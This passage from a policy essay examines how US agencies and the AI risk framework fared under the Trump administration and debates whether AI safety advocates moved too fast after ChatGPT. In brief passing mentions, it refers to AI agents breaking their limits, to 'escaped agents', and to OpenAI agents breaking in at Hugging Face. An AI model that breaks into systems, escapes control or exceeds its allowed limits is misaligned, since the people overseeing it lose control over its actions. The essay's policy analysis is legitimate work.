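| USAID | An act of 1998 | An agency separate from the State Department | Most choices about which projects to fund |
| National Science Board | An act of 1950 | 24 appointed members with staggered six-year terms | Whether a president may remove them early |

### NIST and its risk framework

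Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It is not independent of the Commerce Department, but it has a permanent place in law, industry relies on its laboratories for measurements, and it has long written standards with the companies that will use them.

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework this way. The 2020 law gave it two years, during which it published drafts and collected comments, and it released the framework in January 2023. Most of the work was done before ChatGPT's release. The framework divides an organization's task into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for what, "map" covers where a system could cause harm, "measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them.

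In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework. By February 2026, the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications", according to a letter from nine business groups described in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The groups, which included the American Bankers Association, asked officials to keep the core structure because companies had "invested heavily" in using it. The framework had gained the kind of supporters Patashnik describes, although companies had never been required to follow it.

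The government had also put work into the framework. That same month, a Treasury-led partnership with more than 100 financial institutions finished a version for finance. It keeps the four functions and adds 230 specific controls, such as checking the security and privacy of AI bought from suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's December 2025 draft guide to AI and cybersecurity also builds on the framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Discarding the framework would now mean rewriting guidance that the administration had just helped produce.

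The 2020 law gives weaker protection to the framework's content. It requires updates, so revising the framework doesn't violate it. The law lists fairness and bias among the qualities that NIST is supposed to define, so officials can't easily drop those subjects, but they could reduce them to a few lines and still comply.

NIST's general work on AI has continued, and some has expanded. In July 2026 it began a program that tests models on data withheld from their developers, and in August it agreed to work with the Energy Department on AI for science, ExecutiveGov reports. Its consortium of outside organizations had about 280 members at its peak. When NIST renamed and reorganized the group in 2026, it created separate task groups on bias and on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop also found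 that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so the number of members isn't good evidence of activity.

NIST's work on AI incidents is the best example of its usual method. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in a workshop on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's subsequent plan to revise its standard guide to handling computer security incidents. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended behavior.

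NIST published practices for AI agents with CISA and the National Security Agency on 16 October. The definition of a "control incident" in these practices excludes actions an agent takes on instructions that an attacker planted, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The distinction is useful because hijacked agents need different remedies from agents that break their limits on their own. An old standards agency like NIST can add careful definitions of this sort to its existing guides without seeking new powers.

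Yet the White House stopped NIST's testing center from publishing model assessments. The statute that governs NIST didn't protect the center because it doesn't mention the center.

### CISA after the staff cuts

CISA began as an office of the Department of Homeland Security, which spent years asking Congress to make it a full agency. Trump signed the act that made it one in November 2018. Two years later he fired the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly defended the security of the 2020 election.

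In 2025 the administration halted CISA's work on election security. About a third of the agency's roughly 3,300 employees had left by the end of the year, through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered several departments to reinstate the probationary employees they had dismissed. CISA reinstated its own but put them on leave, and an appeals court suspended the judge's order in April.

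CISA was never legally abolished, and part of its work grew when Trump's June 2026 order gave it a share in running the framework for government access to frontier models. CISA's statute lists broad duties, so officials could comply with it while moving staff from work the president resented to work he wanted.

CISA is also a problem for theories based on party of origin. Lewis would classify Trump as a friendly president for this agency, since he was in office when it was created. He turned against it because of something its director did later.

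### USAID and the limits of a law

President John F. Kennedy set up USAID by executive order in 1961. It lasted 37 years on that basis, through four Republican presidents, before Congress established it in statute in 1998. The agency lasted longer under the order than it later did under the statute, even though a statute is the stronger legal form.

On 20 January 2025 Trump paused most foreign aid. Within weeks officials had put most of USAID's staff on leave, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that 83 percent of the agency's programs were ending. USAID stopped running aid programs on 1 July and the State Department took over what remained, though Congress had not repealed the 1998 provision.

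On 18 March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that the dismantling of USAID probably violated the Constitution, partly because only Congress could abolish an agency it had created. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. The Supreme Court had already refused to block an order to pay for about $2 billion of completed work, but in September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion in other aid. It found, at that early stage, that the aid groups probably had no right to sue.

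These interim rulings did not settle whether a president may close an agency in this way, but they made the closure permanent in practice. Employees found other jobs and partner organizations closed, and a later victory in court could not have brought them back. Congress also weakened the case for defending its own law when it voted in July to take back about $8 billion in foreign aid.

### The National Science Board

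The National Science Board advises the president and Congress and sets policy for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. Its members' terms are staggered so that about a third end every two years. A president who waited for vacancies would need most of a term to appoint a majority.

Trump dismissed the science board in April 2026, before its members' terms ended. The 1950 act gives members a fixed term but doesn't say that a president needs a reason to remove them. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a similar fixed term on another advisory body did not by itself protect a Trump appointee whom Biden had removed. Members of the science board had relied mostly on the custom that presidents let them finish their terms.

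The board still exists in law, and a president can appoint new members. But the long terms were meant to ensure that scientists chosen by different presidents served together, and that protection is gone if each president can replace all 24 members.

### How far the older pattern held

Lewis's central estimate fits these cases fairly well. NIST, CISA and the science board still exist, and even one termination in four would not refute an average across hundreds of agencies. The cases give much less support to the idea that a body built slowly keeps doing its work, because CISA lost a third of its staff and the board lost its members without Congress changing either body's statute.

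The closure of USAID is the clearest break with past practice. Lewis expected agencies created by statute to last longer because ending one takes legislation. Republicans closed the Bureau of Mines through Congress in 1995, after winning a majority there. In 2025 the administration closed USAID first, and Congress approved part of the savings afterwards. A statute protects an agency only if a court acts quickly or enough members of Congress object, and in this case neither happened in time.

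NIST's framework kept more of its function than the other three cases, probably because banks and software companies were using it and had asked for it to stay. Foreign aid also had organized supporters, but many of the people who depended on it lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. That difference explains the results better than how old the institutions were or how long they took to create.

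The damage to USAID will also be harder to undo than the revocation of most orders, because a president can reissue an order in a day. A future president might not need a new law to restore USAID, since it still legally exists, but would have to rehire thousands of people and persuade foreign partners that the next administration wouldn't dismiss the staff again.

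## Policy expertise and the dispute over moving fast

Most of the people behind the 2023 measures still work on AI policy, so a president who wanted to rebuild the measures could find them. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, looked up 35 former Biden staff members who had dealt with AI and found that most had moved to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. The people have lasted better than the government offices, but an expert at a university can't require a company to hand over a model or stop an agency from dropping a rule. Expertise outside government also depends on its funders, and one couple funded much of the work in this field.

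### The organizations and their main donor

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of the movement's members worry about an AI catastrophe. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014.

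| Organization | What it does | Early money from Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University, 2019 | Studies technology and national security | $55 million before its launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND, a think tank that has advised the military since the 1940s | Runs a program on AI and biological risks, among much else | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in spring 2023 |
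| Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2022 | Places technology experts in Congress, agencies and think tanks | $2.9 million to start, $11.8 million in 2023 |

The same people moved between these organizations. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then took over RAND and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon's fellows serve for one or two years, and most have a background in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.* The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies.

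Congress needed outside expertise. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them.

### Objections from the press and Congress

Zwetsloot was answering Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which appeared about two weeks before Biden signed his order in October 2023. The article found Horizon fellows in the offices of Richard Blumenthal and the three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader. Two of the three, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, were Republicans.

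Critics made two main complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the network was distracting lawmakers from existing problems such as bias and privacy. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another critic called the money for AI staff "overwhelmingly lopsided."

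Open Philanthropy replied that it took no part in choosing or placing fellows and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Horizon said it didn't select people for their views on AI catastrophe. An August 2022 document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the donor's interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants didn't need any particular worldview.

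Writing in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert. That is too strong for the fellows, whom Horizon lists on its website, but it fits Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, better. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final.

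The fear that licensing would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors was reasonable but has not come true. Biden's order did not require licenses, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023.

In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order's reporting requirements, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. The same week, the six leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST about the AI Safety Institute's plans to fund outside research, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee.

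The letter named no recipient, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two unnamed people in the field who said RAND was one. In a footnote, the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

Ten weeks after this letter, three of its six signers, Haley Stevens, Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, asked for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Their request suggests that the letter did not express early hostility to the institute, although it is sometimes read that way. They objected to how NIST might choose grant recipients but still wanted the institute.

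Ted Cruz was more hostile. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he repeatedly cited Politico's reporting and accused RAND of helping the government censor speech in the name of fighting misinformation. Most of the critics in that reporting would have rejected his conclusion, since they had wanted more attention to bias and misinformation. Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee.

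Cruz quoted an April 2024 paper in which RAND researchers warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump revoked the order nine months later.

### Where the people and ideas went

Horizon kept its access after the change of president. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Others had gone to the White House and to the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. Fellows often stay in government after their fellowships. Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act, hosted one in his Senate office, though it is unclear whether the fellow worked on the bill.

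This network's work has probably lasted best in chip policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where he became one of the main architects of the chip export controls. Georgetown paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, so CSET's donor didn't ultimately pay for his government work. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article's statement that Trump rescinded the chip rule is true only of the diffusion rule; the October 2022 controls remain.

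Right-of-center organizations had better access in 2025. Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan, had worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. He joined the White House science office that April and left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. Yet the plan's recommendations included model testing and research on controlling AI systems, subjects that Open Philanthropy had funded for years. Either these ideas had spread beyond their first supporters, or people with different politics had reached them independently.

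Conservatives also disagree with one another about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026) describes several coalitions competing for influence. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the argument over regulation one of the most intense battles facing the administration. An expert with good Republican contacts may therefore lose access when a different Republican faction gains influence.

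### Whether the donor base has widened

Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His ties to the Democratic Party are harder to remove. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* cites a Financial Times report that he gave $38 million to a political committee supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. *The $43 Billion Machine*, an attack on the donor network by the conservative Bull Moose Project, puts his political giving at $135 million, all to Democrats.

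Conservatives also criticize grants unrelated to AI. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* focuses on Open Philanthropy's former criminal justice program, including the $11.75 million it gave one group between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson said that the grants supported public safety and lower government spending, and that they ended in 2021.

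Coefficient Giving has funded at least one think tank that Inc. magazine places on the right, with two grants totaling $976,000. The Daily Signal cited the grants to question the think tank's neutrality. Money from a prominent Democratic donor can thus make a conservative organization less convincing to other conservatives, which limits how much a funder can achieve by giving to both sides.

The field still gets most of its money from a few sources. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled for people seeking grants, includes these figures:

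| Funder | Gave to AI safety in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total would fall from 82 percent (400 ÷ 490) to 59 percent (1,000 ÷ 1,700). The shares are approximate because some funders give money through others, and the 2026 figures are forecasts.

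A wider group of donors may still depend on the AI industry. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of grants depends on two companies selling shares to the public. The article also reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant paid for useful outside expertise, but future grants may depend on the value of the companies that such groups investigate.

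Public First, the campaign network that favors stricter rules, has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million of its money came from donors it would not name, so it is hard to know how broad its support is. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the Democrats the network backed in the midterms won and the Republicans mostly lost. Republicans did badly in general that year, so these losses don't prove that Republican voters rejected the network's position.

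### The case against moving so fast

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) makes the fullest published argument that advocates moved too fast. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, wrote it a month after Trump's election, before anyone knew what would happen to the order or the institute. He argued that advocates had tried to get too much from the attention that followed ChatGPT, and gave several reasons why this could make later policy harder to pass.

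Advocates were asking for rules against dangers that didn't exist yet. To get attention, they needed vivid examples, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, officials had a reason to doubt the next warning. Such rules also impose paperwork immediately, while their main benefit is preventing a future disaster. Each fight over them brings opponents together, so they will organize faster next time.

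Leicht also blamed alliances. In Europe, advocates who mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down to protect jobs.

He would have used the time to build, fund and codify the AI safety institutes, because they could gain expertise and credibility without imposing rules on anyone. But he was assuming that AI risks will grow fairly smoothly, giving governments warnings and further chances to act. If 2023 was the only chance, he wrote, advocates should have pushed harder.

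After the Paris summit of February 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not important enough for Democrats to fight for it. Advocates had persuaded leaders such as Rishi Sunak through private expert briefings but had built little public support. Leicht thought such briefings stopped working once politicians believed they already understood AI.

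A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argued that Republican opposition arose simply because Biden's administration adopted some of the advocates' technical proposals. In the commenter's account, the advocates didn't behave like partisans and took their proposals to whoever was in office. If so, more careful language wouldn't have helped much. An executive order can't have a cosponsor from the other party, but the White House could have looked for Republicans willing to endorse it.

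Events have supported some of Leicht's argument. Trump kept the institute but dropped the reporting duty, which fits Leicht's preference for institutions over rules. The warnings Leicht was counting on came in 2026, with Mythos and the escaped agents. But he underestimated how easily an institution without binding rules could become a target, since the White House still stopped the American center from publishing its assessments.

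His 2025 advice has held up less well. He warned against supporting state AI bills and against another fight like the one over SB 1047, because he thought they would do political damage and achieve little. California passed SB 53 seven months later. The law is still in force, and members of Congress have borrowed from it. He also thought Democrats were unlikely to make AI safety a priority in 2026. Many did campaign against the AI industry that year, although often over data centers and corporate power.

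### The case for having acted

Few people have published a full defense of the pace. Pirate Wires reports that Biden's former officials still argue that his administration got AI policy right, which defends the policies more than their timing. The case for speed has to be pieced together from several shorter arguments.

One argument for moving fast was that nobody could count on a second chance. Venkatasubramanian, a critic of the network, told Politico that people in Washington had "a sense that we get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. The second chance came about three years later, with Mythos, but advocates in 2023 could not have known that it would come before a catastrophe.

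Another argument is that Republicans would have attacked whatever the Biden administration did. The Nation (2024) reported in August that Republicans had already promised to reverse the order and block meaningful federal legislation. Their promise shows that the order was in danger, but not that its repeal was inevitable, since Trump kept many of Biden's other orders.

In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, blames the reversal on an aggressive campaign to portray regulation as an obstacle to progress, not on haste or safety advocates. The institute saw early signs of the change in Biden's last months and a similar turn against regulation in the European Union, outside Trump's authority. The campaign explains why binding rules suffered in both places, but it fits the halt to the center's reports less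 well, since those reports didn't regulate anyone.

The 2023 measures did have some defenders, including Republicans. Young, Rounds and two Democratic senators requested $10 million for the institute in January 2024, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In May 2025, eleven days before the Commerce Department renamed the institute, the House China Committee (2025) published a letter from its Republican chairman and senior Democrat asking the department to expand the institute's role against China. The institute's Republican defenders couldn't protect its name or its right to publish, and hardly any Republicans defended the reporting duty.

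### What a different choice might have changed

If Biden's staff had spent another year on the order, it would have come out in the last days of the 2024 campaign, too late for Trump to spend a year attacking it. But most of its deadlines would have fallen after he took office, and his administration could have dropped the unfinished work as easily as it dropped the diffusion rule.

If advocates had put their effort into a law for the institute, as Leicht preferred, they would have found willing Republicans. Besides the two senators, three Republican House members signed the February 2024 funding letter. But a bipartisan bill failed that year even with support from the leading companies. An earlier push might have avoided the election campaign. This is the most plausible way a different strategy could have produced something stronger, though Congress rarely passes a law for an office only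 a few months old.

If the government had done nothing until 2026, Mythos would still have alarmed officials. The three bodies that run the new framework for access to models all existed long before ChatGPT, so the claim that waiting would have left nothing to revive is exaggerated. But the Commerce Department would have had no experienced testers and no agreements with developers. Britain might have supplied some of that expertise if it had still set up its own institute.

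A different set of experts or donors might not have saved the order. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had informed both new export controls and a coming White House action on AI, the Washington Examiner reports. RAND had the same donor and leaders in both cases, yet Trump kept the chip controls he inherited and revoked the order. Experts' connections to Open Philanthropy gave opponents something to attack but didn't decide the outcome when the new president wanted the policy. Moskovitz's gifts to Democrats and the criminal justice grants would have attracted criticism even if the White House had moved more slowly.

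Five years spent building a fully independent AI agency might have brought less protection than its supporters hoped. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, limit the expertise and independence of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. The memo instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay the fees.

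### Evidence that could settle the argument

The people who decided in 2024 and 2025 what to revoke have not fully explained their choices, and advocates on both sides have reasons to defend their past strategies. Several kinds of evidence would be better than their recollections:

- Records from Trump's transition team could show who put the AI order on the list of revocations and whether they objected to its contents, its author or its supporters.
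- Career records could show how many of the institute's testers and Horizon's fellows stayed in government after January 2025, compared with AI specialists hired in other ways.
- An experiment could show Republican congressional staff the same testing proposal, with some of them told that it began under Biden and others that it began under Trump. A large difference in support would point to party, and a small one to the proposal itself.
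- A governor opposed to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would test whether a slower, negotiated law survives a hostile successor.

Preparation for the next crisis can start before this evidence exists. *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* recommends having plans and trained people ready for a sudden shift in opinion, which would most likely follow an AI disaster. That would let a government act quickly without having to work out all its policies in the same few months.

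The next Democratic president's handling of the 2026 access framework may be another test of whether haste and party of origin explain what happened to Biden's order. Trump's officials built the framework in about two months without Congress, so a Democratic president could cancel it on the first day. If that president keeps it, both explanations will look weaker.
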